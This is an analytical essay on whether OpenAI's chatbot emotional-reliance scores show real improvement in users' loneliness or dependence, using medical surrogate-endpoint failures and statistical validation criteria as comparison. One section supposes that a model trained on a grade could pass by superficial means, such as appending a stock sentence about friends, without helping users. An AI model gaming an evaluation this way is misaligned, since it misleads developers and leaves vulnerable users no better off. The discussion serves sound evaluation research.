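# Do better-graded chatbot replies improve users' wellbeing?

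## What a response grade measures and what it is taken to show

Some people come to treat general-purpose chatbots as company. They tell OpenAI's ChatGPT about their day, look to it for comfort, and occasionally write that they prefer it to the people they know. OpenAI treats part of this behaviour as a safety matter. It sets criteria for how the chatbot should answer such users, scores replies against them, and publishes the scores when it releases a model. A higher score means that more replies met the criteria. It is evidence that users end up less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot or in more contact with other people only if someone has shown that these outcomes improve as scores rise.

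A *response-level grade* is a score that an expert or an automated grader gives to one chatbot reply, or one short exchange, against written criteria. A *user rating* is the user's judgement of a reply or session, such as how helpful or engaging it was. The two can easily differ, since a user who wants company may give a low rating to a reply that a clinician approves of. Developers use both to choose a *response policy*, meaning the rules, training or settings that determine how a chatbot answers a class of messages.

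Two more terms come from medicine. A *true endpoint* is the outcome that matters in itself, such as strokes and deaths for a blood-pressure drug. For chatbots, it is loneliness, dependence, social withdrawal (a fall in the amount of contact with other people) or general wellbeing. A *surrogate endpoint* is a quicker or cheaper measure that researchers use in place of the true one, such as the blood-pressure reading. Using a surrogate is justified only if there is evidence that effects on it predict effects on the true endpoint, and statisticians have formal criteria for judging this.

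A response grade becomes a surrogate for users' wellbeing once people treat a higher score as good news about users, even if nobody intended it as a surrogate. In *Helping people when they need it most*, for example, OpenAI credits GPT-5, launched in August 2025, with "meaningful improvements in areas like avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Read strictly, the phrase describes how the model behaves, but many readers will take it to describe what happens to people.

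*Emotional reliance* means turning to a chatbot for comfort, understanding or company. The term doesn't imply that this is harmful or harmless, which is disputed. *Emotional dependence* means emotional reliance accompanied by distress when the chatbot is unavailable or by loss of control over use.

### The figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) shows how such grading works in practice. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal and undesired replies in sensitive conversations, and used them to train the model and then to track its performance. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so the category is closer to dependence than its name suggests. OpenAI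 estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened attachment. The Decoder calculates in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that this is about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI gives an example of how it wants a chatbot to reply when a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks the user, reminds them that it should add to what other people give and not replace it, mentions what real people can offer, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

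OpenAI released the updated GPT-5 on 3 October and later gave three figures for how much its replies in such conversations improved on those of earlier models.

| Reported figure | Replies behind it | Judge | Compared with | Fall in failing replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance up from 50% to 97% | Over 1,000 hard test conversations | Automated grader | GPT-5 of 15 August | about 95% |
| 42% fewer undesired answers | Hard conversations, n=507 | Clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% |
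| About 80% fewer non-compliant replies | Recent production traffic | OpenAI's estimate under its taxonomy | GPT-5 of 15 August | about 80% |

The last column puts the three on a common footing, and they still come out far apart.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the automated score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. (A system card is the safety document that a developer issues with a model.) The score is the share of replies that a language model graded as passing, so failures fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that error rates on the set do not represent ordinary traffic. The initial 49.3% failure rate is therefore largely a result of how OpenAI chose the conversations. A model will score low on a set made from its own known failures, and almost any other model will do better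 on it, just as the worst scorers on one exam tend to improve on the next. Selection accounts for some of the 47-point rise, though probably not all of it.

The meaning of "passed" also shifts somewhat between OpenAI's announcement and the addendum. In the announcement, OpenAI calls these replies compliant with desired behaviour. In the addendum, a reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. A bland, useless answer can therefore pass under the addendum's metric without being the desired behaviour.

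Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed replies in three domains (psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance), with sample sizes of 677, 630 and 507. These add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800" replies that OpenAI says they read, so the 507 evidently counts replies, not clinicians or users. The clinicians' figure of 42% is a relative fall in undesired answers, and the underlying rates are missing. A fall from 50 undesired answers in 100 to 29 would produce it, and so would a fall from 10 to about 6.

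The clinicians' result is puzzling next to the automated one. OpenAI had already said at GPT-5's launch that it did better on reliance, so the comparison with the older GPT-4o should show the larger improvement, but it shows a much smaller one. The clinicians may have read a different mix of conversations, the choice of test cases may inflate the automated figure, or the clinicians may object to replies that the automated grader passes. The last possibility would matter most, because the 97% would then overstate how many of the replies a clinician would accept.

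The production figure comes closest to real use. It covers only replies in real conversations that fall under the taxonomy. If 10 in 100 of those replies had fallen short before, about 2 would now. The figure also depends on detecting those conversations. OpenAI explains that because the signs are so rare, a detector that catches a useful share of the true cases will also flag many false ones. Small changes in how the company measures can shift the numbers substantially.

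All three figures point the same way, and it would be perverse to doubt that the replies changed in the direction OpenAI wanted.

### The scores since then

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, for the model GPT-5.1, lists emotional reliance among the baseline evaluations that the company runs before a release. Later cards add a harder format, in which simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the chatbot. The score in this format is the share of all the chatbot's messages that break no policy, whereas the standard tests count only the final reply.

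In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, scores on that test rose from 0.857 for GPT-5.1 to 0.953 for GPT-5.2 and 0.985 for GPT-5.4, fell to 0.915 for GPT-5.5, then rose to 0.953 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that release. A supplementary card from August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives 0.961 for a revised GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.989 for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Failing messages rose from 11 to 39 in 1,000, though OpenAI classes the two models as largely comparable on this measure. On a separate test for users under 18, with stricter thresholds, the revised model scored 0.921. The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol for emotional reliance in both the simulated conversations and the under-18 test. None of these numbers continues the October series, since OpenAI changes its policies, graders and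 test sets between cards and warns against comparing across them.

According to the August card, OpenAI also tried the revised model on live users and observed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, even though the self-harm score in simulation had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The company said it would investigate the disparities. A test score can therefore fail to match even the replies that real users receive, and how those replies affect users is a separate question.

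OpenAI's cards report these emotional-reliance scores but no measure of users themselves, such as their loneliness or contact with other people. The live test likewise counted replies rather than outcomes for users. These observations cover only OpenAI's cards, not those of other developers.

### Where the grade stops

To get from a score to a conclusion about wellbeing, one has to assume a sequence of causes:

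response policy → reply → user's experience → pattern of use → contact with people → loneliness or dependence

A response-level grade covers only the first arrow. A user rating also covers the user's experience at the moment of rating, but neither covers anything later in the chain.

The specimen reply gets the same grade whatever effect it has on the user, because the reply itself doesn't change. In the hopeful case, the user feels both welcome and slightly challenged, spends less of the evening with ChatGPT, rings a sister, and is less lonely after some weeks. But the user may instead take the reply for a scolding, or skim past it. They may warm to it and stay longer, since it ends with a question, which invites another message. They may cut down on the chatbot but have nobody to ring, and so lose a comfort and gain nothing in return. Or they may see more people and feel as lonely as before.

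Another weakness is that the policy probably covers only a minority of the messages between attached users and the chatbot. If the 0.15% of users who show signs of attachment each wrote as many messages as the average user, and all the flagged messages were theirs, about one in five of their messages would show those signs. The true share is probably lower, because attached users presumably write more than average. The messages outside the policy, such as those about dinner or work, may do as much to form the habit as declarations of affection.

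The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental-health and reliance measures record only whether the model violated policy, when what matters is whether the reply helps or harms the user. This is a fair criticism of the criteria, but a grade based on better criteria would still not measure the reply's effect on the user. A clinician who judges a reply helpful is predicting its effect from the text.

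Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem that brought them there, and that single-session tests provide little information about effects that take days or weeks to appear. The paper presents an argument rather than new data. It mainly criticizes training on users' immediate approval, but the point applies equally to an expert who sees a single exchange.

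Anderson and colleagues also explain that developers rely on quick measures because outcomes require follow-up and arrive too late and too sparsely to make a convenient training signal. A developer can grade thousands of replies before a release but cannot wait months to learn how users fared. Grades can also be useful without serving as surrogates for outcomes. If a chatbot urges a user to drop their friends, that reply is bad whatever the user goes on to do, and a grade can correctly mark it as bad. The same grade becomes a problem when it is used to measure users' loneliness.

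### Why agreement between graders does not help

OpenAI also reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time, across the three domains, on whether a reply was desirable. This agreement rate measures reliability, meaning how consistent the grade is from one grader to another.

The raw percentage is hard to interpret alone, because two people who guess will also agree fairly often. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

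κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose observed agreement is 74%. If the clinicians call half of all replies desirable, chance gives 50% agreement and κ is 0.48. If they call 80% desirable, chance gives 68% and κ drops to about 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair, and one cannot say much more without knowing how often the clinicians gave each verdict.

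Disagreement of this size makes any single verdict less reliable, but it matters less for an average over hundreds of replies, because random differences between clinicians largely cancel. Averaging does not remove an error that the clinicians share. If they all think it helps to nudge attached users towards other people, but the nudge actually leaves many of those users feeling rebuffed and more alone, the clinicians could agree 100% of the time and still grade the worse replies higher. A grade's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the true endpoint, and estimating it requires data on what later happened to the users, which more graders or better-trained ones cannot supply.

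The same goes for agreement between the clinicians and the automated grader, which have shared origins in OpenAI's case. Outside experts reviewed the company's definitions, clinicians wrote ideal replies for it, and OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to score it. When the three October figures improve together, the replies have moved closer to OpenAI's description of a good reply. Whether that description is right about what attached users need remains untested.

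OpenAI corrects for a mild version of this problem in its tests of health advice. In the July 2026 card, it notes that longer answers can raise scores without making the advice any better in real use, and it deducts points for length. It could make this correction because length is easy to count. A similar correction for emotional reliance would require tracking how users fare after the conversation, to learn which features of approved replies leave them no better off.

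## Surrogate endpoints that misled medicine

A measure can be objective, easy to repeat and closely linked to an outcome, and still mislead doctors about whether a treatment works. In the late 1980s, cardiologists tested drugs that reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats and found that treated patients died at a higher rate than untreated ones.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these extra beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, particularly sudden death. It therefore seemed that a drug that suppressed them would save lives.

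Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed extra heartbeats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients whose arrhythmias threatened their lives or caused severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Nobody had yet shown that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a pilot study of 500 patients that was too small to show whether they did.

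The full trial, known as CAST, enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs and wore a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats subsided. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage. A drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), who were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo.

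CAST was an unusually clean test of the surrogate because every randomised patient had already responded. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients. Instead, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after an average of 10 months. The early figures below come from their *Preliminary report* (1989). The final count of total deaths comes from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), and the final count of deaths from arrhythmia comes from Fleming and DeMets.

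| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Early count: patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, plus nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Final count: patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

In the early count, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). In the final count, there were about five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, but there were also more deaths from other causes, with 20 on the drugs and 10 on placebo. Later results showed a higher risk of death with moricizine too.

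An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the harm. The extra beats disappeared from the monitor, and if the patient died some months later, the damaged heart seemed to explain it. The harm became clear only through comparison with the placebo group. A chatbot policy that made attached users lonelier would be just as hard to detect from the replies, since many of those users may have been lonely to begin with.

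Fleming and DeMets sum up the error in a phrase: "A correlate does not a surrogate make." The extra beats went with a higher risk of death, but doctors needed to know whether suppressing them with these drugs lowered that risk, which is a much stronger claim. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

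### Bone density and blood pressure

Osteoporosis is another example. Women lose bone after menopause and become more likely to break a hip or a vertebra. Sodium fluoride, which stimulates bone formation, came into wide use to make their bones denser, though the FDA had not approved it for this. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial in which Riggs and colleagues gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis and followed them for four years. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. Riggs and colleagues concluded that the treatment had also made the bone more brittle.

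Fluoride is perhaps a closer parallel to a chatbot grade than the heart drugs are. Bone density matters because denser bones are usually stronger, but fluoride made bones denser without making them stronger. A reply could likewise gain every feature on a grader's list and still lack whatever made those features a good sign.

Blood pressure has a much better record as a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. In another analysis, of 48 trials and 344,716 people, a reduction of 5 mm Hg cut major cardiovascular events by 10% over about four years, according to the NHS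 Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*. The reduction for stroke alone was 13%, according to the medical reference site GPnotebook.

Doctors trust blood pressure as a guide to stroke risk because researchers repeatedly measured both pressure and strokes with many different drugs. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted it as a reliable guide for low-dose diuretics but warned that it could mislead for a new type of drug. Later trials largely eased that concern, though the benefits for particular diseases still differed between drug classes. Manyara and colleagues also want more evidence before anyone relies on blood pressure to judge renal denervation, a procedure that lowers it by disabling nerves around the kidneys.

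### How a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets explain these failures in terms of the causal paths between treatment, surrogate and outcome. They say their diagnosis of any particular case is speculative, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands how the treatments acted. The chatbot examples below are hypothetical.

A surrogate may predict an outcome without affecting it. Stained fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, so bleaching the fingers doesn't prevent cancer. Suppose that users who have friends tend to do well, and that chatbots mention friends to them more often because these users bring them up. If the grade rewards mentioning friends, training a chatbot to do so with everyone would raise its grade without helping users who have none.

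Alternatively, the disease may affect the outcome through several paths, with the surrogate on only one of them and the treatment having no effect on the others. The surrogate can then improve while the outcome improves less than expected or not at all. For example, a user might be lonely mainly because they work nights in a town where they know nobody. Even if the chatbot answered each declaration of attachment perfectly, those causes of loneliness would remain.

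A surrogate can also miss a benefit that a treatment produces in another way. Interferon gamma, a treatment for children with a rare immune disorder, was supposed to help their cells kill bacteria. Researchers planned to measure only bacterial killing in the placebo comparison, but before the trial began they extended it to count serious infections as well. Interferon cut these infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the original plan would have made an effective treatment look useless. Similarly, if a developer made a chatbot end late-night conversations sooner, users might sleep better and see more people, but the chatbot's grade might not change because each reply would read much as before.

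Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation, and the early cholesterol treatments show how it can cancel a real benefit. Across 50 trials, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but they raised deaths from other causes by 24%, and overall mortality was 1% higher. A later trial of simvastatin found 25% lower cholesterol and 30% fewer deaths, so lower cholesterol went with lower mortality for that drug but not for the earlier treatments. Similarly, a chatbot user who tires of reminders about human company might move to a companion app that never gives them. The first developer's grade would rise while the user became more dependent on a product whose replies that developer never sees.

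A treatment can improve a surrogate without changing the outcome, even when the surrogate lies on the only causal path to that outcome and the treatment has no other effects, because the improvement may be too small or too brief. A handful of better chatbot replies each month could easily be too little to change a user's wellbeing.

### How often anyone checks

Fleming and DeMets chose their examples to illustrate failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail. Their summary of 16 AIDS trials is more informative because it includes treatments that worked. The surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Improvement in this count barely distinguished the treatments that worked from those that didn't. The count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials where treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 where treatment did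 not.

*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a systematic review led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach, examined 37 surrogates that the FDA lists as possible primary endpoints for drug trials in chronic diseases other than cancer. Wallach's team looked for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on a clinical outcome.

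The team found no meta-analyses for 22 of the 37 surrogates. The other 15 had a total of 54 meta-analyses, which covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation, 10 had at least one correlation that the team classed as high (0.85 or above).

The absence of a meta-analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad. The evidence may be in individual trials or unpublished FDA files. Joseph Ross, the review's senior author, told Craven (2024), in *Study*, that some surrogates, such as a standard breathing test for chronic lung disease, are strong. Still, a regulator's acceptance of a measure is weaker evidence than most people would assume. The FDA cautions, in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, that a surrogate that suits one drug programme may not suit another in a different clinical setting.

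Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37 of 109 reports with a surrogate as the primary outcome discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Their CONSORT-Surrogate checklist is meant to change this by adding 11 items for such trials to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. This table lists the main items on the left and, on the right, a hypothetical version for a developer that publishes emotional-reliance scores.

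| What trialists should disclose | What a developer could disclose |
|---|---|
| That the primary outcome is a surrogate, and which target outcome it replaces | Which user outcome the score stands for, or that it stands for none |
| The practical or scientific reasons for using it | Why the developer graded replies and did not follow users |
| Evidence that it is valid for this treatment and population, or the lack of such evidence | Studies that link the score to loneliness or dependence under similar policies, or a statement that none exist |
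| Whether the sample size reflects the smallest surrogate effect that would predict a benefit | How large a rise in the score would matter to users |
| Whether the trial was large and long enough to capture harms | Whether anyone followed users for long enough to see them get worse |
| Plans to confirm the result on the target outcome | Plans for a study of users |
| Whether participants knew before enrolling that the trial would measure a surrogate | Whether users in a live test knew what the developer was measuring |

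Trialists can follow the checklist without redesigning their studies, even if they use unvalidated surrogates, because "no evidence of validity" is an acceptable entry. Manyara and colleagues wrote it for trials but think it could also suit other studies that use surrogates. The least familiar item may be the one on informing participants. They could not find a published trial report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

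### When the treatment is trained on the measure

The comparison with medicine is weakest where it makes grades look worse, which is that developers can train a chatbot to score well on them. Drugs may also be chosen for their effect on a surrogate, and the CAST investigators even chose for each patient a drug that suppressed the extra beats. But a drug is a fixed molecule, so a blood-pressure pill doesn't change in response to the readings. A developer can change a chatbot by rewarding replies that pass and repeating the process until nearly all of them do. OpenAI already uses its taxonomies for both training and scoring.

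Training a chatbot to earn better grades could weaken the link between grade and outcome, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half of a chatbot's replies pass before training, and that 80% of passing replies help the user, compared with 40% of failing ones, so 60% of all replies help. Training then raises the pass rate to 97%. If the link holds, about 79% of replies should now help. But training may have found an easier way to pass, such as adding a sentence about friends and family to otherwise unchanged replies. The newly passing replies would still help only 40% of the time, and the overall figure would stay at 60%. The share of passing replies that help would fall from 80% to about 61%.

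In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) examine when an AI model's prediction of later illness, based on a quick measurement such as a heart tracing, can replace the real outcome in judging a treatment. One requirement is that the treatment must not change the relationship between the measurement and the outcome. This is a much stronger condition than a high correlation, and nobody can test it without outcome data for the treated patients. Training a chatbot on a grade is especially likely to violate this requirement, because it favours any feature that raises the grade, whether or not the feature helps users.

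We don't know how far this has happened with emotional-reliance scores. If the criteria capture most of what helps attached users, training a chatbot to meet them would also teach it to help, which could do a lot of good. The danger that the scores mislead grows with the number of ways a chatbot can satisfy the grader without helping anyone.

Frequent revision also makes chatbot grades harder to validate. Researchers could pool 123 blood-pressure trials because a reading meant much the same thing in each. The meaning of OpenAI's scores is less constant from one release to the next, so evidence that validated one version might not apply to its successor. A developer would have to check the grade against outcomes among users of the newly trained model, and again after substantial changes. It might not have to follow every user, though. In their medical setting, Dean and colleagues use a small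 number of observed outcomes to correct the bias in estimates based on the surrogate.

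## Statistical tests of a surrogate endpoint

Doctors misjudged the heart drugs and fluoride because nobody had checked whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have worked out how to check this. It requires a lot of data, usually from more than one trial.

Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate, and Y the outcome. Here, T is whether the chatbot uses the old or the new response policy, and Y is loneliness. The tests require a value of S for each person, so S is the share of the chatbot's replies to a given user that the grader passes.

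### Prentice's criteria

Most later work starts from Prentice's (1989) definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A measure S is a surrogate for an outcome Y if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. The treatment must therefore affect Y if and only if it affects S. The definition does not cover the size of the effect. Prentice settled for this yes-or-no link because it is easier to apply than a quantitative one.

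Statisticians usually break the definition into four conditions. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write them in terms of distributions, where f(Y | T) means the distribution of Y among people who received a given treatment:

- The treatment affects the outcome: f(Y | T) ≠ f(Y)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | T) ≠ f(S)
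- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y)
- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment: f(Y | S, T) = f(Y | S)

The central condition is capture, which means that the outcome Y is independent of the treatment T given the surrogate S. Once we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment doesn't help predict their outcome. Suppose two groups of users had chatbots whose replies passed 90% of the time, one group under the old policy and one under the new. If the grade captures the policy's whole effect, the two groups should be equally lonely on average.

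A line of probability shows why this condition matters so much:

f(Y | T) = Σ f(Y | S, T) × f(S | T), summed over the values of S

Under the capture condition, the first factor does not depend on the treatment T. If T also leaves the surrogate S unchanged, the second factor does not depend on T either, so the outcome Y cannot depend on T. The treatment can therefore affect the outcome only if it changes the surrogate.

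The reverse inference, from an effect on S to an effect on Y, is less secure. It holds when S has only two values, but Buyse and Molenberghs construct a case with three where it fails. In their artificial data, 20%, 50% and 80% of people have the outcome at the three levels of the surrogate, with or without treatment, so the surrogate captures any effect the treatment has. Without treatment, 10% of people are at the first level, 60% at the second and 30% at the third. Treatment changes these shares to 30%, 20% and 50%, yet 56% of people have the outcome in both groups. A chatbot policy could have a similar result if it replaced middling replies with a mixture of excellent and terrible ones.

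Like the FDA, Prentice warns that a surrogate may not carry over from one kind of treatment to another. He works through an example from breast-cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be wide enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer have the same risk of death whether or not they were in the screening programme. Widening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet.

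A definition of a passing reply has the same problem. Passing replies must benefit users as much under the new policy as under the old one, and so must failing replies. A chatbot that learned to pass by adding a stock sentence about friends would violate the capture condition.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. He cites a large heart-disease trial, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention group did better on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not show the expected difference in coronary deaths. He suggests that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit and may never undo the earlier damage. Similarly, a person who has relied on a chatbot for a year might be slow to benefit from a month of better replies.

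### Why one trial can hardly establish capture

Buyse and Molenberghs apply the criteria to a trial of interferon alpha for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. They examine whether losing at least two lines on a reading chart by six months could stand in for losing at least three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful. The percentages below are calculated from their published patient counts.

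| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines by 6 months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines by 1 year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines by 1 year, among patients without the early loss | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost three lines by 1 year, among patients with the early loss | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

If early loss captured the drug's whole effect, the two percentages in each of the last two rows would be equal apart from chance. The small difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The other three conditions hold at the usual 5% level. Someone who relied only on these significance tests would declare the surrogate valid.

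A small trial tends to give a non-significant result whether or not capture holds, so a surrogate is more likely to meet this condition in a small trial. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that with ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the data would probably show that early loss explains less than three quarters of the effect. A large trial can refute capture, but even a large trial cannot prove it.

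The capture condition can also be confounded even when users are randomly assigned to policies. Randomisation makes the users under the two policies comparable at the start, but the condition compares users who ended up with the same grade, and the grade comes after the policy. Suppose the new policy makes nearly every reply pass. The few users who still get many failing replies will be those with unusually difficult conversations, whereas under the old policy ordinary users got failing replies too. Comparing the two groups at the same grade therefore means comparing different sorts of people. Margueritte and colleagues point out more generally that randomising the treatment removes confounding between treatment and outcome, but not between surrogate and outcome.

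The criteria also require a significant effect on Y, but people want surrogates because such effects are slow and expensive to demonstrate. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, add that the criteria exclude useful evidence, since a trial in which the treatment changed neither S nor Y cannot contribute, even though that result is consistent with S being a good surrogate. Manyara and colleagues call the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

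### The proportion explained

Since no trial can prove full capture, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed to estimate how much of the effect a surrogate captures:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of T on Y after adjusting for S) / (effect of T on Y)

A value of 1 would mean that S accounts for all of the treatment's effect, and 0 would mean that it accounts for none.

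They applied it to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. The drug lowered the log odds of a coronary event by 0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, the reduction was 0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%. For the macular degeneration trial, Buyse and Molenberghs report a share of 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%.

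Freedman and colleagues show how large a treatment's effect on the outcome must be, relative to its standard error, for the estimate to be useful. If the effect is twice its standard error, which is roughly the threshold of significance, researchers have at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it, even when the surrogate captures the whole effect. At four standard errors, the chance is up to 92%. The chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters of the effect is only 73% even at eight standard errors. The cholestyramine effect was about 2.1 standard errors from zero. A trial would have needed about 13,000 men for the same effect to be four standard errors from zero.

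More data would not fix every defect. The proportion depends on the scale, and Freedman and colleagues give an example in which it is 0.50 in log odds and 0.73 in excess odds. They also warn that cholesterol readings fluctuate, so adjusting for a single reading removes too little of the effect even if true cholesterol accounts for all of it. A grade based on a few replies to each user would have the same weakness.

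The proportion explained is also not really a proportion, since it can be negative or greater than one. Molenberghs and colleagues show that it mixes three quantities: how closely S and Y are associated among individuals, the treatment's effect on Y relative to its effect on S, and the ratio of the spread of Y to the spread of S. The third has no bearing on whether the surrogate is good. If a more precise instrument halved the spread of S between people and left the other two quantities unchanged, the proportion explained would double.

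### Comparing effects across trials

Molenberghs and colleagues get round these problems by using many trials and keeping two associations apart.

*Individual-level association* is the extent to which users with better-graded replies are less lonely than other users under the same policy in the same trial. The individual-level R² measures its strength on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between S and Y after removing differences between trials and between treatments.

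*Trial-level association* concerns treatments. Across many trials, do larger effects on S go with larger effects on Y? Each trial contributes one point to a graph, with its effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. In its simplest form, the trial-level R² is

R² = 1 − (variance of the effects on Y around the fitted line) / (total variance of the effects on Y)

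Molenberghs and colleagues also use the control group's average level of the surrogate in the prediction. An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all.

A strong individual-level association would help a developer identify which users are likely to be lonely. The developer needs the trial-level association to choose between policies, because that choice requires predicting how changing the chatbot will affect users.

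No experiment can directly show whether the policy reduced loneliness most in the users whose grades it improved most, because each user experiences only one of the two policies. Margueritte and colleagues point out that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how the two effects are related across individual users.

Molenberghs and colleagues calculated the measures for five sets of data:

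| Data | Surrogate | Outcome | Proportion explained | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months | Vision at 1 year | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Ovarian cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Colorectal cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Schizophrenia, five trials | Symptom scale | Clinician's overall impression | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
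| Schizophrenia, one trial | Symptom scale | Clinician's overall impression | −0.94 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The proportion explained falls outside the range 0 to 1 in two of the five rows, while both R² measures are usable in all five. Only ovarian cancer has a very high trial-level R². To test this surrogate, each group of patients was left out in turn, and the treatment's effect on survival in that group was predicted from its effect on progression. For the 274 patients of a Danish trial, the predicted effect was 0.17 in the model's units, and the effect estimated from the deaths was 0.14. Even this surrogate saves little time in practice, because ovarian cancer may take years to progress and patients typically die within months of progression.

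The schizophrenia results bear most closely on chatbots, since both measures are ratings. The surrogate is a 30-item scale of symptoms, and the outcome is the treating physician's seven-point judgement of how the patient is doing. Both describe the same patient's illness, so they are much more closely related than a grade of a chatbot's reply and a user's loneliness. Yet in the five trials, the treatment's effect on the scale accounts for only 56% of the variation in its effect on the physician's judgement, and Molenberghs and colleagues doubt that the scale can simply replace that judgement.

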